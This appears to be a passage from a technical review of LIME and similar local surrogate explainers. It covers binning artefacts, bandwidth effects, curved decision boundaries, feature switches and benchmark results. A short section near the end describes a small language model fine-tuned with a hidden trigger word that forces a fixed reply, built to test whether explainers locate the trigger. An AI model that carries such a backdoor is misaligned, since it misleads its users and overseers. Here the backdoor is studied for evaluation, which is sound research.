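The inputs at 0.55 and 0.7 get the same coefficient because LIME's sampling and weights depend only on which bins an input is in. Garreau and von Luxburg illustrate this with a kernel ridge regressor, a smooth model that predicts from similarity to training examples, trained on wine data. They explained one wine and then another input drawn from the same bins. Apart from sampling noise, the explanations were identical.

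Unlike KernelSHAP, tabular LIME can't make its surrogate match the black box at every input in a cell unless the black box is constant there. Two nearly identical inputs on opposite sides of a cell boundary can also get quite different explanations. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest this may cause the instability other researchers have measured in LIME.

*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) argues against using the same bins for every input, because a local explanation needs bins that suit the neighbourhood of the input being explained. It compares the practice to dividing one photograph into regions and reusing those regions on unrelated photographs.

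### Unused features and additive models

The theory also gives two guarantees in LIME's favour. The first, already seen with the exclusive-or, is that features the model ignores get a coefficient of zero. Whether an ignored feature stays in its bin is independent of the other features, so the two averages that determine its coefficient are equal. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on a wine model that they built to ignore its last six features.

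The second guarantee covers additive models, however curved their parts are. If f = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), then

βⱼ = (average of fⱼ in x's bin) − (average of fⱼ over the other bins)

No other feature appears in this expression, so LIME never attributes one feature's effect to another. The bandwidth doesn't appear either, because the kernel gives all the other bins of feature j the same weight, and that weight cancels out of their average.

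### Signs that change with the bandwidth

Because the bandwidth cancels, a coefficient that changes sign with the bandwidth is evidence of an interaction. Garreau and von Luxburg found such a change on the wine data when they ran LIME on a kernel regressor 100 times with 1,000 perturbed inputs at a range of bandwidths. The third feature's coefficient changed sign, so two analysts using different bandwidths could disagree about whether that feature supported the prediction.

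An analyst can use this as a test. If a coefficient changes by more than sampling noise between two bandwidths, and both are wide enough for the ridge penalty to be negligible, the black box isn't additive. The test can miss interactions, such as a product of two features, where the first feature's coefficient stays the same at every bandwidth if the second factor has the same average in x's bin as in the others.

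Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large bandwidths and consider the default satisfactory. Large bandwidths make the sign stable, but the stable sign can be wrong, as it is for the exclusive-or with thresholds at the upper quartile.

### A linear model with vanishing coefficients

Binning can hide a feature's effect even when the black box is linear. Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain the same linear model at the same input with four bins per feature and then with five. The model had ten features, each spread evenly from −10 to 10, and they ran LIME 100 times with 5,000 perturbed inputs. The coefficients were clearly different from zero with four bins, but all ten were close to zero with five.

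An input's coefficient is the slope times the difference between its bin's mean and the average of the other bins' means. Five bins have means of −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. For an input in the middle bin, the mean and the average are both 0, so the coefficient is 0. Four bins have means of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and 0 is the boundary between the middle two. The coefficient is 3.33 times the slope for an input just above 0 and −3.33 times the slope for an input just below it.

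This makes the linear model a useful control for the nonlinear tests. For the product x₁x₂, with both features spread evenly from 0 to 1, five bins give two zero coefficients at (0.5, 0.5), although raising either feature raises the output. The linear model x₁ + x₂ also gets two zeros, so the bins are enough to cause the failure without an interaction. For the exclusive-or at the medians, by contrast, the bins leave a difference of 4/3, and averaging over the other feature shrinks it to 0.16.

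The zeros are not absurd in themselves. Garreau and von Luxburg note that KernelSHAP assigns each feature of a linear model its slope times (xⱼ − the feature's mean), which is also close to zero for a typical value. But LIME also gives zero to unused features, so a user who sees a zero can't tell whether the model ignores the feature or the feature's value is in the middle bin.

### Finer bins, or none

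Garreau and von Luxburg suggest more bins, or no bins, for users who care about the exact value of x. More bins make the cells smaller, so fewer inputs share an explanation, but each bin also holds fewer samples. With 100 bins, only about 50 of the 5,000 perturbed inputs fall in the same bin as x on a given feature. Turning off the bins removes the shared explanations, at least when the samples are centred on x. Another option is to fit new bins for each explained input, as the R package localModel does.

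Finer bins do not remove the artefact for inputs that line up with a distant box. With eight bins instead of four, the box in the first table covers two bins on each feature. The coefficient of x₁ is then 0.26 inside the box and 0.20 for an input that lines up on x₁ only. The second value is 78% of the first, compared with 64% for four bins. Garreau and von Luxburg still found the artefact around a smooth bump with ten bins per feature. Turning off the bins helps more, because the weights then fall with actual distance. If the samples are centred on x and the bump is symmetric, an input that lines up exactly with the bump's centre on one feature gets a slope of zero for that feature.

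They also propose keeping the bins but using a different distance in the weights. However, when the weights depend on actual distance, the coefficient of a feature the model uses can be zero at some bandwidths. Garreau and von Luxburg had already found this in *Explaining the Explainer*, where they explained 10x₁ − 10x₂ with ten features. The theoretical coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1 at a bandwidth of 1, but the second was zero at 0.53.

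In the later paper they attribute this mainly to the simplified sampling, but the weights alone can cause it. Suppose a model's output rises linearly with a feature that is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and split into four bins. With distance-based weights, the coefficient at x = 0.3 is positive for bandwidths below about 0.28 and negative for those above. The change that reduces the artefact therefore makes the coefficient's sign depend on the bandwidth, even for a linear model.

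Making the bins finer or removing them does not reliably prevent sign changes in models with interactions. Without bins, sign changes can also occur in additive models, because the surrogate averages slopes over a set of inputs, and a curve such as x·sin(x) + 10 has both positive and negative slopes.

Removing the bins fixes the linear model's vanishing coefficients. The surrogate then recovers the slopes exactly, apart from the small effect of the penalty. Using finer bins doesn't fix the problem, because as their number grows, the coefficient approaches the slope times (xⱼ − the mean). This is the value KernelSHAP computes, and it is still close to zero for typical inputs.

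Turning off LIME's bins has no effect on bins elsewhere in the pipeline. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest on census data and froze it. He then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of three, five or ten bins before passing it to the forest. He explained the forest's predictions for 120 people with LIME's own binning turned off. LIME's age coefficient changed by more than its run-to-run noise under only two of the six binning schemes, while KernelSHAP's did under all six. However, LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs, so noise may have hidden some changes in its explanations.

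## Curved decision boundaries

A straight line approximates a curve well only over a short range. The simplest curved black box, with one feature x and the output f = x², illustrates how short that range is. The result for this case is a new calculation, not a published finding.

Let ξ be the explained input. The perturbed inputs are ξ + σu, where u is a standard Gaussian draw and σ is the width of the neighbourhood, and all of them have equal weight. Their outputs are

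(ξ + σu)² = ξ² + 2ξσu + σ²u²

The middle term is linear in u and has variance 4ξ²σ². The last term is uncorrelated with u, so the regression can match only its average and leaves a variance of 2σ⁴ unexplained. The slope is therefore 2ξ, exactly the gradient at ξ, and

R² = 2ξ² / (2ξ² + σ²)

| Explained input ξ | Width σ | Slope | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | any | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
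| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

The score depends only on the ratio of ξ to σ. More generally, for a quadratic with slope g and second derivative h at the explained input, R² = g² / (g² + h²σ²/2). The slope changes by hσ over one width of the neighbourhood, so a linear surrogate scores well when that change is small compared with the slope.

At the bottom of the curve, the slope is zero and the score is 0 however narrow the neighbourhood is. The surrogate's slope of 0 is the correct gradient, but a user would be wrong to conclude that x doesn't matter, because moving x by 1 in either direction raises the output by 1. For the product of two features at (0, 0), by contrast, changing one feature alone had no effect. A surrogate with a high score can also mislead. At ξ = 1 with σ = 0.5, it predicts that moving x to −1 will lower the output by 4, but the output stays the same.

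### Too wide and too narrow

Most experiments on curves use classifiers. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where its predicted class changes, usually where a class probability crosses 0.5. A linear surrogate also has a boundary, which is a straight line when there are two features. Researchers can plot both boundaries and check whether they run in the same direction near the explained input.

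Two small examples, also calculated here for the first time, show what can go wrong. Both black boxes output 1 on one side of a boundary and 0 on the other, and the perturbed inputs again come from a round Gaussian cloud centred on the explained input. In the first example, the boundary is straight and lies one unit from the explained input. In the second, the boundary is the parabola x₂ = x₁², and the explained input lies on it at (1, 1), where the slope is 2.

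| Width σ | Straight boundary: samples beyond it | Straight boundary: R² | Parabola: rise of the surrogate's line (correct value 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0006 | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.13 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.58 | 0.55 |

With the straight boundary, the neighbourhood can be too narrow. At a width of 0.25, a sample of 5,000 will usually contain no input from the other side. The black box's output is then constant, every coefficient is zero, and R² is undefined because there is no variation to explain. Widening the neighbourhood solves this, but R² never exceeds 0.64 because a linear function can't reproduce a jump from 0 to 1. This limit applies even when the explained input is on the boundary and the surrogate's line coincides with it.

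With the parabola, the risk is choosing too wide a neighbourhood. The surrogate averages the boundary's direction over everything the cloud covers, including the far side of the parabola, which slopes the other way. As the cloud widens, the surrogate's line turns towards the horizontal. It then describes the parabola as a whole, and a user would wrongly conclude that x₁ matters much less than x₂ at (1, 1).

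An analyst who widens the neighbourhood to reach the decision boundary may include too much of the boundary's curve. If an input is further from the boundary than the length over which the boundary is roughly straight, any neighbourhood centred on that input will either miss the boundary or include too much of its curve.

### LIME on two moons

The standard test data for curved boundaries are the two moons, a pair of interlocking crescents, one per class, generated with scikit-learn. The curve is built into the data rather than the black box, but because there are only two features, researchers can plot the trained model's own boundary and compare the surrogate with it.

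Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, trained a random forest on part of a set of 1,000 such points, and it had an AUC of 0.93 on the rest. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then ran LIME at its default bandwidth on three inputs in different parts of the plot. LIME's three lines had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each input. Near one input, the boundary sloped down but LIME's line sloped up.

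LIME's default sampling is enough to explain the similarity. With two unbinned features, the weighted samples are centred only 47% of the way from the data mean to the explained input, with a spread of 0.73 standard deviations. If two inputs are two standard deviations apart, the centres of their weighted samples are therefore less than one standard deviation apart. The two sets of samples overlap heavily, so LIME fits nearly the same data twice and returns nearly the same line.

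To measure the mismatch, Laugel and colleagues drew new points uniformly from a ball around the explained input and calculated the AUC of the surrogate's output for separating the forest's two classes. The AUC was lower in small balls than in large ones, whereas a local explanation should do better close to the input. LIME did worst where the forest's boundary departed from the overall trend of the data.

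### Sampling around the nearest boundary

Their remedy was to move the neighbourhood. Their method, Local Surrogate, works in three steps:

1. It searches in growing spheres around the explained input until it finds the nearest point that the black box puts in another class.
2. It draws new samples uniformly from a ball around that point, so that both classes are present.
3. It fits the linear surrogate to those samples.

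In the parabola example, this means placing the cloud on the boundary, where a narrow cloud gives nearly the right direction and still includes samples from both sides.

Laugel and colleagues compared the method with default LIME and with a version of LIME whose bandwidth they tuned for each data set. Besides the two moons, they used random forests trained on four real data sets. The table gives average local AUC. On every data set, Local Surrogate's scores also varied the least from input to input. (They put the radius of the evaluation ball at 0.05 of the distance to the furthest data point, though for the two moons their text also gives 0.2.)

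| Data | LIME | LIME, narrower kernel | Local Surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the two moons, the only data with a planted curve, nearly all of the gain comes from the narrower kernel, and moving the neighbourhood to the boundary adds just 0.01. As well as shrinking the neighbourhood, narrowing LIME's kernel moves the centre of the samples closer to the explained input, from 47% to 80% of the way at the bandwidth of 0.5 used to plot the two moons. On the real data, which have more features, tuning the kernel barely helped, and Local Surrogate performed clearly better.

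The new neighbourhood also changes what the coefficients mean. They describe what separates the two classes at the nearest crossing point, so an input right beside the boundary and another far behind it can get the same explanation. An input in the thin arm of a crescent has a boundary on each side, and the explanation covers only the nearer one. This kind of explanation is useful to someone who wants to know what would change the prediction, but it doesn't give the gradient at the input.

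In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) objected that Laugel and colleagues had turned off LIME's bins, which they said compromised the algorithm and made the two methods incomparable. The objection is fair as a defence of default LIME, whose errors on curves also depend on where the bin edges fall. It is weaker on the narrower question of whether a straight line fitted this way follows a curved boundary, which can only be tested without bins. Sokol and colleagues also left the bins out of their own two-moons example.

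### Trees in place of lines

That example compared a linear surrogate with a small decision tree. Both were fitted around one carefully chosen input to imitate a random forest trained on 1,000 two-moons points. The linear surrogate gave the horizontal feature a weight of −1.10 and the vertical feature 0.69. With a threshold of 0.5, it would have put part of the red crescent in the blue class. Under the tree's rules, an input was blue if its horizontal value was at most 0.265 or its vertical value was above 0.609, and red if its vertical value was at most 0.609 and its horizontal value was between 0.295 and 0.528. Sokol and colleagues judged from the plots that the tree was better and reported no fidelity score.

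Three of the same researchers, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach, ran a similar comparison in *FAT Forensics* (2019), a paper about their software toolbox. They pointed out that an almost vertical line at about 0.25 would have approximated the forest's boundary easily, but their linear surrogate produced a tilted line because of how the data were distributed. It therefore gave weight to the feature on the vertical axis, which hardly mattered there. The tree surrogate cleanly cut off the left arm of the blue crescent. Since a good straight line existed and the fitting procedure missed it, the error came from the neighbourhood rather than the linear form. The researchers suggested that weighting the samples could correct the tilt, but expected that weights that work in general would be hard to find.

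The choice of black box also favoured the tree surrogate, because a random forest's boundary, like the surrogate's, consists of steps parallel to the axes.

Lahiri and Edakunni (2020), in *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees*, used a smoother black box, a support vector classifier with 99% accuracy on an artificial data set with two features. Their surrogate was a linear model tree, which splits the inputs into regions as a decision tree does and fits a separate linear or logistic model in each. They fitted the tree to samples from a neural network trained to generate points similar to the training points nearest to the input being explained.

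LIME's linear surrogate could not follow the curved boundary, and it could not separate the classes in a broad band through the middle of the plot. It still agreed with the classifier on 90% of LIME's samples, so this score did not reveal the missed boundary. The model tree agreed with the classifier on 96% of its own samples, but the two figures are not directly comparable because LIME's samples were scattered widely and the model tree's stayed close to the training data.

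Lahiri and Edakunni made a fairer comparison on real data by fitting both the linear surrogate and the model tree to LIME's samples, with binning turned off and the samples centred on the explained input. On four classification tasks, the linear surrogate agreed with the black box, a random forest, on 88% to 93% of the samples, and the model tree agreed on 97% to 99%. On three regression tasks, also with random forests, the model tree had a quarter to a third less error than the linear surrogate.

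A more flexible surrogate can lose its advantage outside the samples it was trained on. When Lahiri and Edakunni tested each surrogate on the other method's samples, the model tree's agreement on the breast cancer data fell from 0.99 to 0.62, while the linear surrogate's fell from 0.93 to 0.91. They attributed the drop to noise in LIME's samples. The tree may also have learned details of a small region that did not apply further away.

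One test used shallow decision trees as black boxes, so the features behind each prediction were known. It measured the share of features on an input's path through the tree that appeared in the top half of the explanation's feature ranking. The model tree recovered 75%, 82% and 82% of them on three data sets, and LIME recovered 72%, 81% and 98%. The surrogate that reproduced black boxes more closely was not reliably better at identifying the features they used.

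### Sampling at the chosen width

Narrowing LIME's kernel can leave almost no samples with any weight, so the explanation can fail even when the black box is not flat, as happened with the exclusive-or. *s-LIME* showed the same failure without bins in 2022, on a random forest trained on wine data. At a bandwidth of 0.1, almost all the weight was on the explained wine, and every coefficient was zero. Raising the bandwidth from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. R² never rose above about 0.6 for the two wines whose scores the paper plots.

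The proposed remedy is to draw the samples at the intended width and weight them equally. For tabular data, this means sampling from the same Gaussian distribution as C-LIME, which can be as narrow as the curve requires if the black box is differentiable.

The experiments compared the two samplers, each at the bandwidth with the highest average R². On COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, this score rose from 0.42 with LIME to 1.00 with the other sampler for a logistic regression, and from 0.31 to 0.79 for a small neural network. It fell from 0.36 to 0.34 for a decision tree and stayed at 0.30 for a random forest.

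Trees and forests did not benefit because their output is flat between splits. With a small enough cloud, s-LIME returns zeros for them too, and the paper acknowledges that these zeros are correct gradients but useless explanations. It recommends a wider cloud or a surrogate made of rules. Better sampling provides enough nearby samples but does not help where the output is flat, and a wider cloud brings back the problem of fitting a linear surrogate to a curve.

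The best width also varies between inputs. For a deep network that classifies light curves of stars, three inputs had their best scores at widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. A single width for a whole data set will therefore be too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others.

### Flexible surrogates in 2026

Two proposals from 2026 replace the linear approximation with one that can curve. Both report higher fidelity on real data sets, but neither tests its explanations against a decision boundary known in advance.

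In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026) present HF-LIME (high-fidelity LIME). It samples directly from a ball around the explained input, with distances that match LIME's kernel. Its surrogate is a spline made of hinge functions, which are zero on one side of a chosen point and rise linearly on the other. They tested the method on three kinds of black box, using five data sets and six kernel widths, and measured the root-mean-square error on 50,000 fresh samples.

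On average the error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. An existing method that combines the same sampler with a linear surrogate had already reduced it by 47%, so much of the improvement comes from the sampling. How much the hinges add depends on the black box, as these errors at LIME's default width show:

| Black box | LIME | Ball sampling, linear surrogate | HF-LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest, wine data | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
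| Neural network, diabetes data | 0.242 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| Neural network, breast cancer data | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |

In the last row the linear surrogate has the lower error, although Shrestha and colleagues describe HF-LIME as the best in every setting.

The error measure also can't show when a neighbourhood is too narrow. If the black box barely changes within the ball, even a surrogate with all coefficients at zero has a small error. At a width of 0.1, HF-LIME's error on the wine forest is only 0.005, but a user can't tell from that figure alone whether the surrogate found any structure or just matched a nearly constant output.

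Converting a hinge-based surrogate into feature weights can also mislead, even when the surrogate is exact. HF-LIME takes each hinge's coefficient as its contribution and aggregates the contributions that involve the same feature. Suppose the black box is f = |x|. Two hinges meeting at zero, each with a coefficient of 1, reproduce it exactly. If the aggregation is a sum, x gets a weight of 2 everywhere, although the slope is −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Showing the user the two hinges would avoid this.

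In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) start from an ordinary decision tree, replace its abrupt splits with smooth transitions, and adjust the whole tree to fit the black box's outputs near the explained input. Their black box was a neural network with four hidden layers. On California house prices, R² was 0.297 for a linear surrogate, 0.890 for an ordinary tree and 0.960 for the smoothed tree. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the linear surrogate did best, with 0.865 against 0.506 for the ordinary tree and 0.713 for the smoothed tree. The smoothed tree had the highest R² on the other six data sets, though it reached only 0.518 on wine.

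The extra flexibility made the explanations less repeatable on some data. On images of handwritten digits, the average similarity between explanations from repeated runs fell from 0.98 with the linear surrogate to 0.82 with the smoothed tree. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that the variation reflects greater expressive power and may help to find a more faithful explanation, but this doesn't help a user who runs the method only once.

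They also varied the depth of the black box and found that the linear surrogate's R² often fell below 0.2 with three or more hidden layers. Depth alone can't be the cause, because their main experiment used four hidden layers and the linear scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.89.

The paper's only plot of a decision boundary uses two features of the wine data, with a random forest as the black box. The ordinary tree surrogate has a stepped boundary, and the smoothed tree has a rounded one, which the paper calls a faithful approximation of the forest. But the forest's own boundary is stepped, so a rounder boundary is not evidence of a closer match.

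## Feature weights that switch with another feature

When a model's slope changes gradually, a linear surrogate is usually accurate within a narrow neighbourhood. In other models, a feature's weight changes abruptly when another feature crosses a threshold. A credit model, for example, might put one weight on salary for younger applicants and a different one for older applicants. The model is exactly linear within each age group, so a linear surrogate can match it perfectly if the perturbed inputs stay in the same age group as the applicant being explained.

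### Networks with a built-in switch

Lee and colleagues built such switches into two of their hand-made networks. Both networks take features in pairs, a continuous feature x and a categorical feature c that is either 0 or 1. In the switching test, c selects the weight of x, so that each pair contributes

w₁x if c = 0, and w₂x if c = 1

In the cancellation test, c = 1 removes the contribution of x altogether:

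wx if c = 0, and 0 if c = 1

One example of cancellation is a model that lowers a patient's predicted risk of death when the patient's temperature is normal. This inference fails if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. The networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their total input is negative, so a very large weight on c can switch a unit off whatever the value of x.

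The data have ten features, plus ten cancelling features in the cancellation test. Lee and colleagues initialised new models for each of the five trials and used the explainers in Captum, a library for PyTorch models. Captum's LIME, like KernelSHAP, replaces features with a baseline (here 0) rather than using quartile bins, so its coefficients are contributions to the output.

The reference answer comes from replacing the two features of a pair with 0, one after the other, and recording how the output changes. The switching test replaces x first, while c still has its actual value, so x gets the full w₂x when c = 1. Replacing c then changes nothing, so c gets 0. The cancellation test reverses the order. Replacing c restores the contribution of x, so c gets −wx, and replacing x then gives x a value of wx.

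### One prediction worked by hand

A small example, calculated here rather than taken from the benchmark, shows where LIME's error comes from. Suppose w₁ = 1, w₂ = 3, x = 2 and c = 1, so the output is 6. LIME can keep or replace each of the two features, which gives four perturbed inputs.

| x | c | Network's output | Surrogate's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| kept | kept | 6 | 5 |
| kept | replaced by 0 | 2 | 3 |
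| replaced by 0 | kept | 0 | 1 |
| replaced by 0 | replaced by 0 | 0 | −1 |

If all four combinations are equally common and have the same weight, each coefficient is the average output with the feature kept minus the average with it replaced. The coefficients are (6 + 2)/2 − 0 = 4 for x and (6 + 0)/2 − (2 + 0)/2 = 2 for c, while the reference values are 6 and 0. LIME in effect multiplies x by 2, the average of the two weights, although the network uses 3 at this input and never uses 2. The surrogate's R² is 0.83.

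A kernel that favours kept features doesn't solve this. As the kernel narrows, the coefficient of x rises towards its correct value of 6, but the coefficient of c rises towards 4. The total squared error is smallest when each feature keeps its value in half of the weighted samples, so no bandwidth brings both coefficients to their reference values.

The reference value of 0 for c is open to dispute. Changing c from 1 to 0 while holding x fixed lowers the output from 6 to 2, so a user could reasonably expect a weight of 4. LIME's coefficient of 2 is halfway between 0 and 4, so its error would be the same size against either.

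When c is 0, the error disappears. Replacing c with 0 then has no effect, and LIME correctly gives x the coefficient w₁x and c the coefficient 0. LIME is accurate when c is 0 and inaccurate when c is 1 only because the baseline is 0. With a baseline of c = 1, the reverse would be true.

Averaging the weights is more misleading when they have opposite signs. Suppose w₁ is −5 instead of 1. The output at x = 2 and c = 1 is still 6, and x still raises it from 0. But when c is replaced by 0, the output is −10. LIME therefore gives x a coefficient of (6 − 10)/2 = −2 and c a coefficient of 8, and a user would conclude that x lowered the output.

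LIME makes a milder error when the effects of the two features cancel. With w = 3, x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 0, and the reference gives x a weight of 6 and c a weight of −6. LIME gives them 3 and −3. The signs are right, so the opposing effects are visible, but the weights are half as large as they should be.

### Measured errors on switching and cancellation

The table gives the mean squared error against the reference, with the standard deviation over the five trials. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values directly from a random sample of feature orders. All rows except the last are for the hand-built networks.

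| Explainer | Linear control | Switching weights | Cancellation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME, plain linear fit | 0.000 | 0.099 ± 0.082 | 0.179 ± 0.040 |
| LIME, lasso | 0.005 ± 0.001 | 0.090 ± 0.075 | 0.092 ± 0.022 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 ± 0.108 | 0.470 ± 0.116 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 ± 0.067 | 0.055 ± 0.013 |
| LIME, plain linear fit, trained networks | 0.001 ± 0.001 | 0.104 ± 0.084 | 0.253 ± 0.059 |

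On the switching test, each explainer's standard deviation is between 83% and 92% of its mean error, so these figures don't support a ranking of the four explainers. The similar ratios suggest a common cause for the spread. Some trials may have used networks with a larger gap between w₁ and w₂, and in the worked example the squared error grows with the square of that gap. If all the explainers ran on the same five networks, comparing them network by network might reveal consistent differences, but Lee and colleagues report only the averages.

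On cancellation, the explainers' errors differ enough to rank them. Shapley sampling has the smallest error, followed by LIME with lasso, LIME with a plain fit, and KernelSHAP. Errors in different columns are not comparable because they depend on the size of the weights and the number of features, so LIME's larger error on cancellation doesn't mean that cancellation is harder to explain with LIME than switching is.

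Most of KernelSHAP's error on cancellation must come from the way it estimated the Shapley values, most likely because it used too few perturbed inputs. Its error is 0.470, compared with 0.055 for Shapley sampling, which estimates the same values. Lee and colleagues attribute the errors of LIME and KernelSHAP to fitting a linear surrogate to a nonlinear model. That can't fully explain them, because with enough samples the coefficients of KernelSHAP's linear fit equal the Shapley values for any model.

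Much of LIME's error probably has the same source. In both worked examples, LIME's coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, so the 0.055 roughly measures the error from averaging alone. A kernel that favours kept features could at most double that error, but LIME's is 0.179, more than three times 0.055. Fitting the surrogate in this test also requires estimating 21 numbers, and Lee and colleagues don't report how many perturbed inputs they used. Lasso, which suppresses small noisy coefficients, halves the error.

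An error of 0.000 on the linear control rules out mismatched units and too strong a penalty, but the sample of perturbed inputs may still be too small for the nonlinear tests. LIME fits a linear network with no residuals, so it recovers the coefficients exactly from any sample large enough to determine them. Its fit to a nonlinear network does leave residuals, which distort the coefficients when the sample is small.

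On the switching test, LIME's error was similar on the hand-built networks (0.099) and the trained ones (0.104). On the cancellation test, its error was higher on the trained networks (0.253) than on the hand-built ones (0.179), but the trained networks had also learned the cancellation rule less well, with a prediction error of 0.160 compared with 0.032 for the switching rule.

The three gradient-based explainers in the benchmark had no error on the hand-built switching networks and errors of 0.084 to 0.124 on the trained ones. Part of the increase may come from imperfect training. But these explainers also depend on a network's internal structure, so their perfect scores don't show that they would handle a switch in an ordinary network.

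LIME handles another kind of cancellation in the benchmark well. In a classifier with several classes, some features add the same amount to every class's score, so they never affect the predicted probabilities. LIME gave these features no weight on the hand-built networks and almost none on the trained ones. This case is easy for LIME because the features are irrelevant for every input, whereas c matters only when x is not 0.

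### AND and OR

An AND rule is an extreme switch, because any one false input stops all the others from mattering. Lee and colleagues code true as 1 and false as −1 for both the ten inputs and the output. When the output is false, their reference divides the output change of 2 equally among the k false inputs, giving each a weight of size 2/k, and gives the true inputs 0. When all ten inputs are true, each gets a weight of size 2/10. The reference for OR is the same with true and false exchanged.

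| Explainer, hand-built networks | AND | OR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME, plain linear fit | 0.064 ± 0.001 | 0.064 ± 0.001 |
| LIME, lasso | 0.058 ± 0.001 | 0.059 ± 0.001 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.355 ± 0.008 | 0.352 ± 0.004 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.010 ± 0.000 | 0.010 ± 0.000 |

If the inputs are true or false at random, setting all ten weights to zero gives a mean squared error of 0.092. LIME's error of 0.064 is only about a third lower, and KernelSHAP's coefficients have almost four times the all-zero error.

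Suppose that five of the ten inputs are false. Each should get a weight of 0.4. For each false input, LIME compares the perturbed samples in which it stays false with those in which it becomes true. Making it true changes the output only if the other four have also become true, which happens in one of every 16 samples. The coefficient is 2/16 = 0.125, less than a third of the reference value, and it halves with every additional false input. When only one or two inputs are false, the coefficients equal the reference values.

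If all perturbed inputs have equal weight, this shrinkage produces an average error of 0.032 over random inputs, which is half of LIME's measured error. The kernel shrinks the coefficients further because it gives less weight to perturbed inputs with many replaced features. Sampling noise also adds to the error.

For Shapley values, by contrast, the averaging introduces no error. The false inputs play identical roles, so they must get identical shares, which match the reference values exactly. The 0.010 for Shapley sampling is therefore noise from the limited number of random orders, and the 0.355 for KernelSHAP can't result from its linear form.

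LIME scores the same on AND and OR, as it should, because each rule is the other with the labels swapped. One gradient-based explainer, which multiplies each feature by its gradient, had an error of 0.094 on AND and 3.287 on OR. Lee and colleagues provide no reference weights for other Boolean formulas because they found it hard to define a suitable baseline.

### A trigger word in a language model

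Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to reply with a single fixed token whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle" and to answer as usual otherwise. They scored explanations by the share of their weight that fell on the trigger word.

Lee and colleagues also trained a version especially hard to obey the trigger. On that version, removing parts of the prompt one at a time scored a perfect 1.000, Shapley sampling 0.669, LIME 0.367 and KernelSHAP 0.135. They again attribute the low scores to nonlinearity. But if the reply depends only on whether one word is present, it is a linear function of LIME's zeros and ones. A prompt can contain hundreds of tokens, each with its own coefficient, so too few perturbed prompts could explain the low scores here too. If the trigger word is split into several tokens, the reply might depend on all of them together,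 as in an AND rule, which is not linear.

### Coefficients that depend on the region

Unlike a categorical switch, a continuous switch makes it possible to measure how the error changes with distance from the switch. Yoon, Arık and Pfister (2019) used continuous switches in *RL-LIM*. They drew eleven features independently from standard Gaussian distributions and defined three functions, each equal to X₁ + 2X₂ on one side of a boundary and X₃ + 2X₄ on the other.

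| Function | Where it equals X₁ + 2X₂ |
| --- | --- |
| Syn1 | X₁₀ < 0 |
| Syn2 | X₁₀ + exp(X₁₁) < 1 |
| Syn3 | X₁₀ + X₁₁³ < 0 |

The black box was the function itself, so imperfect training couldn't affect the results. Yoon and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between the surrogate's coefficients and the true ones on the explained input's side of the boundary. For a Syn1 input with negative X₁₀, the true coefficients are 1 for X₁, 2 for X₂ and 0 for everything else, so an explanation with all coefficients at zero would be at a distance of √5, or about 2.24.

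They introduced the functions to test a rival to LIME, which they renamed when the paper appeared in a journal as Yoon, Arik and Pfister (2022), in *LIMIS*. Their method fits the surrogate to real training examples instead of invented neighbours, and learns which examples to use:

1. It records the black box's output for every training example.
2. A neural network takes the input to be explained and one training example, and estimates how useful that example would be for the explanation.
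3. The method fits a ridge regression to the examples it selects. During training, it rewards the network when the surrogate's prediction for the explained input is close to the black box's, and penalises it for selecting many examples.

The table gives the distance from the true coefficients, averaged over the three functions. SILO and MAPLE are earlier methods that use ensembles of decision trees to choose the relevant training examples.

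| Method | 1,000 training examples | 2,000 training examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 1.64 | 1.56 |
| SILO | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| MAPLE | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| LIMIS | 0.40 | 0.29 |

LIME's explanations of individual inputs were about as far from the true coefficients as a single linear model fitted to all of Syn1, which ignores the switch. That model's coefficients for X₁ to X₄ are 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1, the averages of the coefficients in the two formulas. Its distance from the true coefficients is √2.5, or about 1.58, on both sides of the switch.

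Yoon and colleagues trace this to LIME's use of ordinary distance, which treats all eleven features alike. Two inputs can be close on ten features and still lie on opposite sides of the switch. They used AUC to measure how well each method's choice of examples separated those on the correct side from the rest. On the three functions, LIME scored between 0.50 and 0.53, close to chance, while MAPLE scored between 0.55 and 0.67 and LIMIS between 0.69 and 0.78.

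### Near the switch and far from it

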